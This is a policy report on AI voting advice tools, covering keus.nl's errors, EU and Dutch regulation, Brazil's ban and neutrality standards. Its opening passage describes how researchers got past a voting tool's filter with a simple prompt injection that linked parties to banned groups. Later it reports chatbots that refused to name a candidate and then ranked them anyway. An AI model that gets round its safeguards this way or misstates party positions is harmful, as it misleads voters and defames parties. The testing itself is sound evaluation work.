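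The researchers bypassed the filter by opening with a harmless question about education and digitisation and then asking which party was most likely to represent the values of a blocked term. This is a simple form of prompt injection, in which a user words the input so that a model does what its makers tried to prevent. It worked for every blocked term. When asked about the Osnabrücker Landmark, a banned right-wing extremist group, the tool named the liberal FDP and attributed a "liberal and cosmopolitan attitude" to both. It also linked the FDP to the "Free National Socialists", apparently because of the word "free". In a run with slightly different capitalisation and a different chat history, it had replied that no party represented those values.

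Few undecided voters will type such a question, and its wording already assumes that some party fits. The main risk is probably that someone will deliberately elicit a false statement about a party and circulate the screenshot as the finding of a neutral voting aid. A questionnaire with fixed answers can't be misused this way. The team didn't systematically test wahl.chat's protection because that tool screens its answers rather than the questions, so the comparison between the two tools doesn't cover this risk.

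### The failure of keus.nl

Local elections are harder still, as the Dutch tool keus.nl showed before the municipal elections of 18 March 2026. *Vragen van het lid Bikker (ChristenUnie) aan de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken* (Bikker and Heerma, 2026), written questions and answers between a member of parliament and the interior minister, identifies Anthropic's Claude as its underlying model. In mid-February, local media in Gouda, Leiden and De Ronde Venen reported that AI voting aids were misleading voters. Most of the coverage concerned keus.nl. According to the Ministerie van BZK, the complaints included nonexistent parties and questions on matters that a municipal council doesn't decide.

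*Dutch Municipalities Warn Over AI Voting Tool’s Errors, Promote Official Guides*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, reports more errors by keus.nl. In Arnhem, the tool listed GroenLinks and the PvdA separately although they were running together, used a local party's old name and included the PVV, which wasn't standing there. Particle.news' *AI Voting Tool Keus.nl Pulled Offline After Errors Trigger Political Scrutiny* adds that the tool recommended parties from Elburg to voters in Tilburg. Its maker, the IT specialist Mark Keus, said that every repair created new errors and that he had received insults, threats and warnings of legal action from political parties. He took the site offline by 25 February, after 70,766 uses by his own count, and left a message calling it an interesting experiment with AI that still had too many defects.

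Most of these errors look avoidable. The list of parties standing in Tilburg is public, and ordinary software can reject any name that isn't on it. The minister wrote that answers from language models remain unreliable even under very strict instructions. That is a fair point about instructions, which a model may not follow, but a check in the program's code works whether or not the model follows them. Getting the parties' positions right is much harder, because a small local party may never have written down its opinion on parking charges, and checking a list can't supply it.

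Keus also stopped showing users where an answer came from, because the source notes were often wrong. A model that writes its own references can invent them. If the software instead links to the passage it retrieved, the document exists, but the passage may not support the answer. Without sources, a voter in Tilburg could notice a mistake only if they already knew the local parties.

### What conventional tools and scripted chatbots teach

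A voting aid has to be accurate and also leave its users better informed. The evidence for conventional tools is fairly good. The meta-analysis by Munzert and Ramirez-Ruiz found effects on turnout and party choice. This evidence calls for caution, partly because people who fill in a Wahl-O-Mat are already more interested in politics, so they would be more likely to vote even if the tool did nothing.

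Random assignment removes this problem. In an experiment with 2,308 participants in Flanders, Jacobs tested whether a voting advice application helped young voters place a fictional party on the left–right scale. The party was fictional so that participants could not rely on its reputation. The tool improved their placements, and an observational study of 1,221 people during a real campaign was consistent with this finding. Users apparently learned something about how political positions relate to one another, beyond the result the tool gave them.

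Before generative AI was widely available, researchers added chatbots to voting advice tools to help users with difficult statements. Kamoen and Liebrecht (2022), in *I Need a CAVAA*, describe two studies of these combined tools, the first with 229 participants. *Hi voter I can assist you* reports a test of another version with 149 university students. That version used AI only to work out what the user was asking, and the researchers wrote every answer themselves so that none would favour a party. In a review of this work, Zhu and colleagues report that chatbots with prepared answers can raise political knowledge, especially among people who know less about politics.

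Prepared answers have an advantage for neutrality because an editor can read all of them before the election. But the chatbot can answer only questions that somebody anticipated, so a user who asks how two parties differ on a subject outside the questionnaire gets no answer.

### Experiments with generative voting aids

The VAA Bot removes that restriction. It uses a language model to write answers, drawing on official party documents that it retrieves. *Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions* (2025) evaluated it in three experiments aimed at young adults. The bot improved their knowledge of where the parties stand, but had weaker effects on their vote preferences and opinions of the parties. The paper's full title says the tools "do not change party evaluations", which is a stronger claim than the abstract makes.

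This pattern suggests that a chatbot can inform young voters without pushing them towards a party, but a weak average effect can hide individual changes that cancel out. If ten users out of a hundred switch from party A to party B and ten others switch from B to A, average support for both parties stays the same although a fifth of the users have changed their minds. That would be a good result for a voting aid if all twenty moved closer to their own views, and a bad one if they moved at random. To tell which happened, an experiment has to compare each user's choice before and after using the chatbot with the party that fits them best.

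It is also unclear whether a voting aid should leave its users' preferences unchanged. A voter who learns that her usual party wants to abolish a benefit she depends on has a good reason to reconsider. The neutrality of the advice depends on whether the information was correct and whether the tool treated the other parties the same way.

Zhu and colleagues studied a chatbot, built on GPT-4o with custom instructions, that conducts the whole questionnaire as a conversation. In the week before Germany voted in the 2024 European election, 331 German citizens recruited through a paid research platform talked to it and then filled in a survey. Users could first ask the chatbot anything. They then chose parties and topics and gave their opinion on ten statements, one at a time, while the chatbot explained how each answer compared with the parties' platforms. At the end, it ranked the parties.

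The typical session lasted about ten minutes, and only 39% of the participants got through all ten statements, even though they were being paid. This suggests that a conversation takes more patience than clicking through a list. Of the 555 messages from the open part that the researchers classified, 31% were about a particular party and 23% about a topic, such as which parties support electric cars. Another quarter had nothing to do with the election.

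Participants liked the tool. On a scale from 1 to 7, their median agreement was 5 both that they now understood the political landscape better and that they felt more motivated to vote. One interviewee had found the Wahl-O-Mat's explanations "a wall of text", and another admitted looking only at its percentages. They valued being able to ask the chatbot what a term meant or how two parties differed.

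The odds of reporting a larger gain in knowledge were about twice as high for people without a university degree as for people with at least a master's degree. This agrees with the German simulation, in which less educated voters stood to gain more from Gemini's advice. But attitudes to AI mattered more than education. The odds were about three times as high for participants who thought AI was good for society as for those who thought it was bad, which suggests that the ratings partly measure enthusiasm for the technology.

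The larger weakness is that the study measured how informed people felt, with no test of their knowledge and no comparison group. The chatbot also used no retrieval, a deliberate choice to keep it simple, so the party positions came from GPT-4o's training. A participant could have learned a false position, felt better informed and given the chatbot a 6. This is a realistic worry because, in the Dortmund study, even a tool with access to the party programmes got a quarter of the answers wrong by the Wahl-O-Mat's standard.

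The sample leaned left. The Greens were the favourite party of 24% of participants, twice their share of the eventual vote, while the CDU/CSU was the favourite of 7% but won 30% of the vote. The participants were also largely people whom the older voting advice applications already reach, since 88% had used the Wahl-O-Mat before.

Users further to the political right saw more bias in the chatbot. Each step to the right on an 11-point scale multiplied the odds of perceiving more bias by 1.32, so a person at 8 had about five times the odds of a person at 2. They may have been right, given how GPT-4o answers party questionnaires, or they may have perceived bias because they expected it from an AI product. The ratings alone don't show which explanation is correct. Either way, a tool that conservatives distrust will help them less, even if its answers are accurate.

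In the ten follow-up interviews, all but one person asked for references to the original sources. Several described the chatbot as a place to start preparing for an election, after which voters would do their own checking. Some praised its counterarguments, but others worried that it merely echoed their views. One said it "hasn't changed my opinion" but had helped them sort the parties.

### From supervised tools to ordinary chatbots

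We can infer little from these results about voters who consult ChatGPT on their own before an election. The VAA Bot's users learned from official party documents, while a general chatbot may use a news article, a campaign page or only its training. Zhu's chatbot led its users through both parties and topics in a set order, and the researchers afterwards warned them not to rely on it as voting advice. Ordinary users get no such structure. They ask one or two questions, often after telling the chatbot a lot about themselves in earlier conversations, and stop when they get an answer they like.

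The participants also differed from the voters of most concern. Researchers recruited them and asked them to use a tool, whereas those voters turn to a chatbot because they are undecided and short of time. Such voters may follow its advice more readily than study participants do, but they may also soon forget it.

None of these user studies set out to measure the harm done by wrong answers. The Dortmund team counted errors but observed no voters, and the user studies did not check whether everything participants were told was true. An experiment could connect the two by randomly giving some users correct positions and others the kinds of errors that wahl.chat made, then comparing their choices. This would be hard to justify in the week before a real election, because some participants would vote based on false information, but researchers could use fictional parties, as Jacobs did.

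## What the law and regulators require

On 13 March 2026, five days before the municipal elections, interior minister Heerma told Bikker that nobody in the Netherlands had the power to act against AI voting aids that fail to inform voters reliably, clearly and transparently. When keus.nl recommended parties from the wrong town, its maker took the site offline voluntarily. A European Union law may cover such tools from the end of 2027. Brazil has gone furthest, forbidding chatbots to recommend candidates.

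### The Dutch government's response

Pieter Heerma, the minister, gave neutrality as the reason for this gap. He regards voting aids as part of the election debate, in which the state must not take sides, so the government had never tried to influence them. The concern is real, because an official who orders a tool's maker to correct its account of a party's asylum policy has to decide what that policy is, and the official works for a minister from one of the competing parties. But correcting some of keus.nl's worst errors, such as recommending parties that weren't on the ballot, would have needed no such judgement. The state also helps to fund StemWijzer's maker and evidently doesn't regard that as taking sides.

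Bikker also asked who is liable when a tool misinforms voters. Heerma referred to an earlier answer, which doesn't mention liability. He advised parties that find errors to contact the tool's maker, and voters to also follow debates, read programmes and talk to other people. The Electoral Council asked municipalities in its newsletter to warn their residents.

In *Verzamelbrief verkiezingen*, a letter to parliament of 4 March, Heerma (2026) reports that the ministry had begun talks with Anthropic and OpenAI but mentions no commitments from either. The ministry has a firmer arrangement with X, Meta, TikTok, Google and Snapchat, which have agreed to prioritise its reports during elections. It made two such reports around the October 2025 election. The companies judge these reports by their own terms of use, and the ministry cannot order them to remove anything.

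An arrangement of this kind would do little about chatbots in any case. Officials can find and report a misleading post because it stays online, but a chatbot advises each voter in a private conversation, and its advice may differ from one voter to the next.

Heerma had promised to tell parliament before the summer whether the state could and should safeguard the reliability of voting aids. In his letter of 2 July (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2026), he treats that promise as fulfilled but says he is still studying the question, with the data protection authority among his advisers. The letter differs slightly in tone from the warnings, since it mentions wider participation and better debate as possible benefits of AI. The next Dutch elections, for the provinces and water boards, are on 17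 March 2027.

### Whether voting advice is high-risk under the EU AI Act

In March, Heerma pointed to the EU's AI Act as a likely source of rules. Apart from a few outright bans, the Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, and its Annex III lists uses that fall in this category. One entry covers AI systems "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election or referendum" or "the voting behaviour of natural persons in the exercise of their vote". It excludes systems whose output voters never see, such as software for planning a campaign's logistics.

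An AI voting aid seems to fit this description. Its makers build it for people who are deciding how to vote, and WAHLWEISE told its users that they could be sure of voting for the right party. The text doesn't require an intent to favour one side. Conventional tools already influence votes, so a maker can expect an AI version to do so too.

A maker could reply that the tool informs voters and leaves the influencing to the parties, which is roughly what the German agency says about the Wahl-O-Mat. The Act's preamble partly supports this reply, because it justifies the entry by the risk of undue outside interference with the right to vote. The Act also exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they only prepare a decision that a person then makes, but it never exempts systems that profile people. A tool that uses a voter's political opinions to work out her best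 party comes very close to profiling, at least if the maker can link the answers to her.

General chatbots are harder to classify, and their status depends mostly on the word "intended". Heerma's answer paraphrases the entry as covering systems deployed to influence voters. Under the Act, a system's intended purpose is the one its provider gives it in instructions, advertising and technical documents. OpenAI and Anthropic present their chatbots as general-purpose assistants, and neither advertises them as a way to choose a party. On this reading, ChatGPT is outside the category even if many people ask it how to vote.

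The opposite reading starts from the Act's preamble, which expressly allows for general-purpose systems that are high-risk in their own right. A provider that knows millions of people ask its model for voting advice, and trains the model to give it in a certain way, has arguably made voting advice one of the product's purposes. It would also be odd if a provider could remove a chatbot from the high-risk category by adding a sentence to the terms of use while the chatbot's answers stayed the same.

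I find the first reading more likely to prevail, because the definition of purpose depends so heavily on the provider's own statements. Heerma seems to agree, since he writes that national law offers too little to regulate the "other" chatbots that people use as voting aids. Under that reading, a student project with a few thousand users would have to meet the high-risk duties, but the chatbot that most voters consult would not. Someone who builds a voting aid on top of Claude would become the provider of a high-risk system, even though Anthropic isn't one. The Wahl-O-Mat would fall outside the Act, which doesn't count software that only carries out rules written by people as AI.

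The Act requires makers of the tools it covers to manage risks, keep logs and documentation, provide for human oversight and state how accurate the system is. But makers of election tools assess their own compliance, so no outside body has to approve a voting aid before its launch.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported that month. The Dutch elections of March 2027 will therefore take place eight and a half months before the duties apply. The Netherlands also needs a national law to give its supervisors their powers under the Act, and in March 2026 the government was still drafting it.

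### What EU law already asks of general chatbots

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the language models that chatbots run on. Since August 2025, their developers have had to document the models and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. According to The Next Web, the European Commission has been able since August 2026 to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

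Bikker and Heerma's exchange presents this as existing supervision of bias and distortion, which is a generous reading. The code of practice that the Commission endorsed for these developers names harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, and a model tuned to steer millions of voters would surely qualify. A model that mistakes CDA voters for PVV voters because it doesn't know the parties well enough is much harder to classify that way. These rules set no standard for how well a chatbot must match voters to parties.

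The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires very large services to assess and reduce their negative effects on electoral processes. These are services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the European Commission has designated as very large. Grok on X and the AI answers in Google's search engine are features of designated services, so the duties cover them. A chatbot with its own website has these duties only if the Commission designates it as a very large search engine or platform. An independent tool such as keus.nl is far too small to be designated.

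The Dutch consumer and market authority (ACM) coordinates the law's enforcement in the Netherlands. In *Terugblik op de invulling van de Digital Services Coordinator (DSC) rol*, ACM says it handled 26 reports around the parliamentary election and received only two around the municipal elections, despite a campaign to encourage reporting. It passes information to the Commission, the main supervisor of the largest services. The review doesn't mention chatbots. A system that relies on reports is poorly suited to them, because a voter who is matched with the wrong party usually doesn't know there is anything to report.

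In December 2025, the authority also asked the designated platforms for their own evaluations of the parliamentary election. According to Heerma, all of them responded, though some were still working on their evaluations. Because such reviews come after the election they cover, they can only help improve later ones.

The EU's rules on political advertising would also matter if parties began paying for a place in chatbots' answers. Since October 2025, these rules have required labels that show who paid and how the advertiser chose the audience. Tech Policy Press notes that the large platforms responded by refusing political advertisements in the EU. Unpaid recommendations aren't advertising, so the rules don't cover the errors that the tests have found.

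### Brazil's ban

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) runs the country's elections and writes detailed rules for them. On 2 March 2026 it unanimously approved *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026), which adds a paragraph on AI to the campaign rules. Under this paragraph, companies that offer "artificial intelligence systems" or equivalent technology through internet applications may not "rank, recommend, suggest or prioritise" candidates, campaigns, parties or alliances of parties, even if a user asks. They also may not "issue opinions, indicate an electoral preference, recommend a vote" or otherwise favour or disfavour anyone politically, "directly or indirectly".

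The rule applies to providers of any size, not to voters, so it covers a small AI voting aid as well as ChatGPT. It would forbid even an aid that matched people correctly using documents they could check, because a match is a ranking. Nunes Marques, the judge who drafted the rule, said it was meant to prevent algorithms from interfering in how people decide their vote. He was objecting to the activity itself, so better accuracy would not answer his objection. Tech Policy Press published a criticism of this approach, arguing that a blanket ban gives up the chance to reach voters at their own level of knowledge.

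The paragraph specifies no penalty. The resolution mentions a daily fine elsewhere, but only for breaches of a different article. Diogo Rais, an electoral lawyer, told AFP that the court could still order daily fines, though nobody has fixed the amounts in advance and a company could challenge them.

In an order of 27 July, the TSE (2026) required AI services and platforms with more than five million monthly users in Brazil to file a compliance plan by 16 August, seven weeks before the vote. The plan must describe the technical safeguards against recommending a vote, the defences against users who try to bypass them, and a schedule of stress tests before and during the campaign. General promises aren't enough, and the court's president can order an audit. A provider that doesn't file a plan gets five working days to submit one. Until it files, the court publicly lists it as having failed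 to file, can demand the same information directly, and bars it from registering to carry paid political content.

These consequences are mild for a company that sells no political advertising, and they are also slow. If a provider missed the deadline, used its five days and then took the ten working days allowed for answering a request, the court would first receive information in the second week of September, with less than four weeks left.

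Mendes (2026), in *Planos de big techs ao TSE citam rótulos para IA*, reports that eleven platforms filed plans, which included ways to avoid vote recommendations. In its *Plano de Conformidade* (2026), OpenAI accepts that the required safeguards apply to ChatGPT's own answers, including those based on a web search. It excludes content from other companies' apps that run inside ChatGPT, saying it cannot be responsible for that content. OpenAI also states that no measures can remove every risk, since the same question can produce different answers. Language models do vary in this way, which is a problem for any absolute ban because a single forbidden answer proves a violation without showing that the safeguards are poor.

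### How chatbots behaved under the ban

AFP tested compliance within weeks. The Star published its report as *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026), and Black Belt News Network carried a fuller version. When AFP asked ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini for the best candidates, all three ranked politicians. ChatGPT's "honest conclusion" favoured Tarcísio de Freitas, the governor of São Paulo, and Romeu Zema, although Freitas had ruled out running for president. The chatbots ranked President Lula between second and fifth, and they put his main rival, Flávio Bolsonaro, last or left him out. OpenAI replied that it trains ChatGPT not to favour candidates, and Google said that Gemini's answers depend on the user's prompt.

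A more systematic test by the Institute for Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro had an awkward result for the court. The institute asked seven chatbots the same questions in March, before the rule took effect, and again in May. The questions included whom to vote for and which candidate was best on crime, health or the economy. *Boca de IA* (2026) reports the percentage of answers that ranked or prioritised candidates.

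| Chatbot | March | May |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 0 | 100 |
| ChatGPT | 82 | 91 |
| Gemini | 91 | 91 |
| Perplexity | 100 | 91 |
| Grok | 100 | 82 |
| Claude | 17 | 55 |
| DeepSeek | 73 | 36 |
| Average | 66 | 78 |

The average rose after the ban, but Meta AI accounts for the entire increase. In March it blocked election questions, and in April Meta replaced the underlying model. Without Meta AI, the average fell from 77% to 74%. The other changes are hard to interpret because the samples were small. Judging by the May percentages, each chatbot gave about eleven relevant answers, so ChatGPT's rise amounts to roughly one answer. The rule appears to have made little difference by May.

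ITS Rio also read the ban strictly. Because there was no settled case law, it counted any ranking of candidates as a violation, whatever the criterion. In one published example, Claude declined to say which candidate was best, then went through the candidates, starting with the poll leader. Most people would see this as a refusal followed by news about the race, but a court might see it as a violation because the resolution forbids companies to "prioritise" candidates.

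The same difficulty came up on the eve of the election. Caparroz (2026), in *IAs não dizem em quem votar, mas quase sempre citam Lula primeiro*, describes a study by the Fundação Getulio Vargas, a Brazilian research institution, in which chatbots avoided recommending a candidate but put Lula first in 98.7% of the answers that named both him and Flávio Bolsonaro. Caparroz stresses that this is not a sign of political preference. Chatbots may simply start with the sitting president or the leader in the polls. Alphabetical order would have put Bolsonaro first, whether by first name or surname. Developers could remove the pattern by shuffling the names, an easy way to comply with the strict reading.

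Other reports from the campaign are less reassuring about recommendations. *Chatbots erram sobre eleições e chegam a sugerir candidatos, diz estudo* (Lopes, 2026) covers an August study by the campaign group Eko in which chatbots made errors about the election and sometimes suggested candidates. A week before the vote, The Brazilian Report's *Chatbots refuse to pick a candidate for Brazilian voters* (2026) found that chatbots declined to choose a candidate and then chose one anyway, much as they had in Wales. It added that the court saw little reason to worry. Open recommendations may well have become rarer between May and October, but the studies used different questions, so they can't establish a trend.

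Under an agreement with ITS Rio, federal prosecutors receive the institute's reports and contact providers that break the rule (MPF, 2026). In early September, prosecutors were investigating the technology companies' conduct and asked the court about its meetings with AI platforms, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Procuradoria investiga atuação de big techs e pede informações ao TSE* (2026). *Como a Justiça Eleitoral está aplicando as novas regras de IA?* (Archegas, 2026) reports that a project following the electoral courts found novel interpretations of the AI rules and difficulties in applying them.

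Nascimento (2026), in *Cinco testes para chatbots eleitorais em 2026*, argues that the ban lacks public tests of whether chatbots obey it. This is partly because the July order requires companies to run stress tests but reserves the detailed results for the court, so voters had to rely on journalists, campaigners and researchers. One reason for the secrecy is that a published list of successful tricks would help people use them, but an overall failure rate would reveal much less.

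### The United States

No federal law in the United States regulates the voting advice that chatbots give, and Congress has passed none of the AI bills before it. State laws on AI in elections mostly concern deepfakes, which are fabricated images or recordings of candidates. A few general rules could apply in limited cases. Corporations may not contribute to federal candidates, in money or in kind, so a developer that arranged with a campaign to have its chatbot recommend the candidate would be taking a serious legal risk. Under a July 2025 executive order, federal agencies must buy only ideologically neutral language models, but the order covers only government purchases, so voters cannot rely on it.

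A ban like Brazil's would probably fail in a US court. In *Mills v. Alabama* (1966), the Supreme Court held that a state could not make it a crime for a newspaper editor to publish an election-day editorial urging a particular vote. A rule that bars a company's product from recommending a candidate restricts the same kind of message. A duty to treat all candidates equally would face a related objection, because the Court held in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974) that a state could not force a newspaper to print candidates' replies.

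Both cases involved people who chose their words, but no one at OpenAI chooses the words of a particular answer. In a 2025 case against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to treat a chatbot's output as speech. Still, developers decide how their models should handle politics, and users have their own interest in receiving the answers, so I expect the protection to extend at least partly to chatbots.

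States have more room to regulate false statements about voting procedure. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court accepted that they may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about how to vote. Such a prohibition covers someone who uses a chatbot to spread a false polling date. It doesn't obviously cover a chatbot that gets the date wrong by accident, and it doesn't address one that recommends the wrong candidate.

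### What each approach could enforce before an election

| Approach | What an authority can do before the vote | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Warn voters (Dutch data protection authority) | Test chatbots and publish the results | Cannot change the chatbots |
| Negotiate (Dutch interior ministry) | Ask companies for safeguards | Companies can decline |
| Classify as high-risk (EU) | Nothing until December 2027, then enforce duties on accuracy and documentation | Probably misses general chatbots |
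| Ban recommendations (Brazil) | Demand plans, order audits, seek fines in court | Unclear what counts as a ranking, and no fixed penalty |

A warning is the fastest of these options. The Dutch authority issued its first one eight days before an election, without any new legal power. But a warning reaches only people who follow the news, and those most likely to accept a chatbot's advice may not be among them. Negotiation can also work quickly if a company wants to cooperate. Dutch officials had a chance to negotiate because the providers had already announced measures against voting advice, but the officials had no way to make those measures work.

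The EU's approach is better suited to making lasting improvements than to correcting tools during a particular campaign. A maker that has to state its tool's accuracy will need to measure it, which keus.nl's maker apparently never did systematically. But an investigation takes months, and a snap election such as Japan's leaves only weeks.

Breaches of Brazil's ban are easier to prove than breaches of a duty to be neutral. A regulator can show that a chatbot recommended a candidate from its answer alone, whereas showing that its advice is skewed requires invented voters, party positions and a matching rule that the company will dispute. The court weakened much of this advantage by also forbidding companies to "prioritise" candidates or favour them "indirectly", because almost any list of names could arguably break that rule. A narrower ban on naming a preferred candidate would have been easier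 to enforce in seven months, though it would still have denied voters a correct match.

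## Standards a voting advice chatbot could be held to, and how to test them

Brazil's ban is hard to apply because nobody has settled whether listing the poll leader first favours that candidate. Any standard for chatbots has the same problem, because neutral voting advice can mean at least six different things, and a tool can be neutral in one sense and plainly unfair in another.

### Rival meanings of neutrality

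| Meaning | What a tester measures | How a bad tool could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Naming no party | Refusal rate | Refuse everyone, including voters it could help |
| Equal exposure | How often each party comes up | Pick parties at random |
| Agreement with a benchmark match | Share of voters who get their best match | Get the large parties right and never name a small one |
| Equal error rates | Share of each party's voters who get another party | Be wrong equally often about all of them |
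| Unchanged advice | How often a new wording or language changes the party | Always name the same party |
| A disclosed rule | Whether an outsider can recalculate the result | Publish a slanted rule |

Equal exposure can mean that a chatbot mentions every party in its reply, or that it recommends every party equally often. Mentioning every party adds only a little reading time, unless the ballot is very long. Recommending every party equally often makes sense only if the voters who ask are evenly divided among the parties.

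*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that no tool can be neutral in every respect, where neutrality means not favouring some political viewpoints over others. It gives several reasons. The political spectrum has no neutral point, because moderate views are also a political position, and taking no position tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. No one can fully verify neutrality, because the consequences of an answer are uncertain and the intent behind it is hidden. Developers also train models on text and human ratings that carry biases. Because the output is partly random, a model that is balanced on average can still be biased in a single reply.

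Some of these arguments matter less for voting advice than for political conversation in general. A matching rule needs no neutral point on the political spectrum, because it measures distances from the voter's own views. The arguments apply more to the choice of issues, because no formula can determine the right mix of statements. The argument about inaction applies to refusals, because a voter who gets no answer has to rely on what she already knows, and she probably knows more about large parties than small ones.

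Fisher and colleagues still think neutrality is worth pursuing. They borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and describe eight ways to approximate it. In a single reply, a model can refuse to answer, give related information without answering, present all reasonable views, or take a side and label the bias. Across all its users, a system can treat everyone the same ("uniform neutrality"), mirror each user's leanings ("reflective neutrality"), or disclose its own biases. In the eighth approach, systems with different leanings would balance one another across the market.

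Voting advice brings uniform and reflective neutrality into conflict. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that uniform treatment "may fall short" when the answer has to be personal, and give recommending a candidate as an example. Mirroring the user makes the answer personal but comes close to sycophancy. A matching rule largely avoids this conflict because it applies the same formula to every voter but can recommend different parties.

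Fisher and colleagues propose disclosing a system's biases with a "political nutrition label" that would break down its leanings by dimension, such as economic and social, with separate labels for different countries and languages. A voter who wants advice would learn more from a label showing how often the tool fails to recommend each party to that party's own voters, because the opinions a model expresses are a poor guide to which parties it recommends.

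More recently, *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) tried to build a definition of neutrality from interviews with senior experts, who converged on a flowchart. It first classifies the user's prompt and then applies standards for that type of prompt, since a reply that is balanced for one question may be slanted for another. It gives a yes-or-no verdict of "approximate neutrality", though the researchers do not claim that theirs is the only or best definition. So far the method covers only left and right. Gemini's errors with German voters mostly stayed within the left or the right, so this kind of check could easily miss them.

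*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) counts a reply as neutral if people on opposing sides of an issue approve of it. Its surveys found that people who strongly disagree on an issue often agree on what makes a good reply. This seems a reasonable test for a description of the parties' positions, but it is a weak test for a recommendation, because people can approve of advice without knowing whether it is right. None of the people Zhu and colleagues interviewed could recall a specific false or biased statement by the chatbot, and one had accepted its recommendations at face value until the conversation turned to possible inaccuracies.

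### Two imperfect tools and 100 voters

Suppose 100 voters ask for advice, and the benchmark matches 50 of them to party A, 30 to B and 20 to C. Tool X wrongly sends 12 A voters to B, 12 B voters to A, 8 A voters to C and 8 C voters to A. Tool Y gets every A and B voter right but sends all 20 C voters to A.

| Party | Best match for | Tool X names it to | Of these, correctly | Tool Y names it to | Of these, correctly |
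|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 | 30 | 70 | 50 |
| B | 30 | 30 | 18 | 30 | 30 |
| C | 20 | 20 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 60 | 100 | 80 |

Tool X recommends each party exactly as often as it should and has the same error rate, 40%, for each party's voters. But it gives the right recommendation to only 60 of the 100 voters, while Tool Y does so for 80, even though it never recommends party C.

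A voter who has no idea which party suits her should prefer Y, which has an 80% chance of finding it. Party C would prefer X, because if everyone followed the advice, Y would leave C with no votes, while X's errors would cancel out and the parties would get the 50, 30 and 20 votes that match the voters' views. But matching shares are weak evidence of good advice, because they show only that each party gains as many misplaced voters as it loses.

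Strictly equal recommendations would be a poor compromise. A tool that recommended each party to about a third of the voters would have to recommend a different party to at least 16 of A's 50 voters, even if it could identify every voter's best match.

These counts also treat all errors as equally bad. If C's voters agree with A almost as much as with C, Y's mistakes do them little harm. Atkinson and Saproza's measure, congruence missed, would show this. Their results are a real example of the conflict, since Gemini agreed with the benchmark for about two-thirds of the voters but recommended the AfD far too often and Die Linke far too rarely.

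The conflict disappears if a tool makes no mistakes, because it then has both the right shares and equal error rates. High accuracy is not enough, since a tool that is right for 95 of 100 voters can still never recommend a party to the five voters it suits best. A standard should therefore require figures for each party alongside the overall accuracy. If the tool never names a party to the voters it suits best, that should count as a failure, however high the overall accuracy.

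### What reformers want, and the objections

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, wants providers to block voting advice because nobody can verify how a chatbot arrives at it. It also said that AI systems that do give voting advice should meet the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as accuracy and consistency. The second demand is more useful because testers can measure accuracy and consistency, and makers can improve them. A block would deny voters even a correct match with a party, and one that worked only some of the time could favour a party.

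Writing for Liberties, Simon would accept personal voting advice from chatbots only if it is highly accurate and consistent, and if the providers are open about how it works and can be held to account for it. Otherwise, their chatbots should direct voters to official election sites or trusted voting advice applications. She points out that general chatbots disclose no clear method, do not give reproducible results and have no dedicated public oversight when they advise voters. She doesn't accept a disclaimer as a substitute, since ChatGPT and Gemini often ranked the parties right after writing that they could not. Liberties suspects that such disclaimers make the figures that follow seem more credible. That is plausible, but the organisation did not test how readers respond to them.

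The conditions are sensible but include no numerical thresholds, so a provider could just declare that its accuracy is high. Referrals also depend on a voting advice tool being available. Liberties ran its test less than three weeks before the Hungarian election, using a draft of Voksmonitor's questionnaire because the tool was not yet public. A chatbot could not have referred voters to it at that point.

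Zhu and colleagues recommend that makers of AI voting aids design them to cite primary sources and explain how they work, who built them and what their risks are. They also recommend involving outside experts, a diverse oversight committee, and independent auditors who are free to try to make the tool fail. Certification by an auditor or an electoral commission would spare users from having to judge everything themselves. One interviewee had asked for "some company" to certify the chatbot as neutral. But certification is valuable only if the certifier tests the advice. If it only checks that a committee exists and the documents are in order, users will put more trust in the chatbot's descriptions of party positions, even though these may be wrong.

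Another recommendation is that chatbots offer counterarguments, because participants reported more often that the chatbot reinforced their opinions than that it challenged them. This would reduce sycophancy but could introduce a new imbalance. Zhu and colleagues had trouble getting language models to generate consistently conservative arguments. A chatbot with that weakness would give weaker counterarguments to progressives than to conservatives, so testers would need to compare the quality of the arguments each group receives.

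Van Veggel and colleagues (2026) report that roughly half of the local politicians in their study thought developers should not evaluate the quality of arguments but could summarise those the parties give. Most accepted some use of AI if the information was accurate, politically neutral and transparently sourced. Such summaries avoid the problem with wahl.chat, which judges whether promises are realistic, but a faithful summary of a party's argument will repeat any false claim in it.

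In an article for Tech Policy Press, Marie Erikson wants to preserve chatbots' advice and regulate the influences on it, starting with advertisers. OpenAI has been testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and a company that earns money this way has an incentive to steer users towards conversations where advertisements fit. She also cites a study in which some Canadians and Americans changed their planned votes after talking to chatbots instructed to argue for a party. She first proposes that chatbots show users when and how an advertiser targeted them with a political message.

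To address accuracy and bias, Erikson would require companies to adopt internal policies on voting advice. Independent auditors could check both the policies and the advice. A politically independent agency could oversee the audits. Where none exists, universities and civil society groups could do the work if they had funding and access to data. She concedes that most voters would not read an audit but expects the press to report the results, as it did with the Dutch authority's findings.

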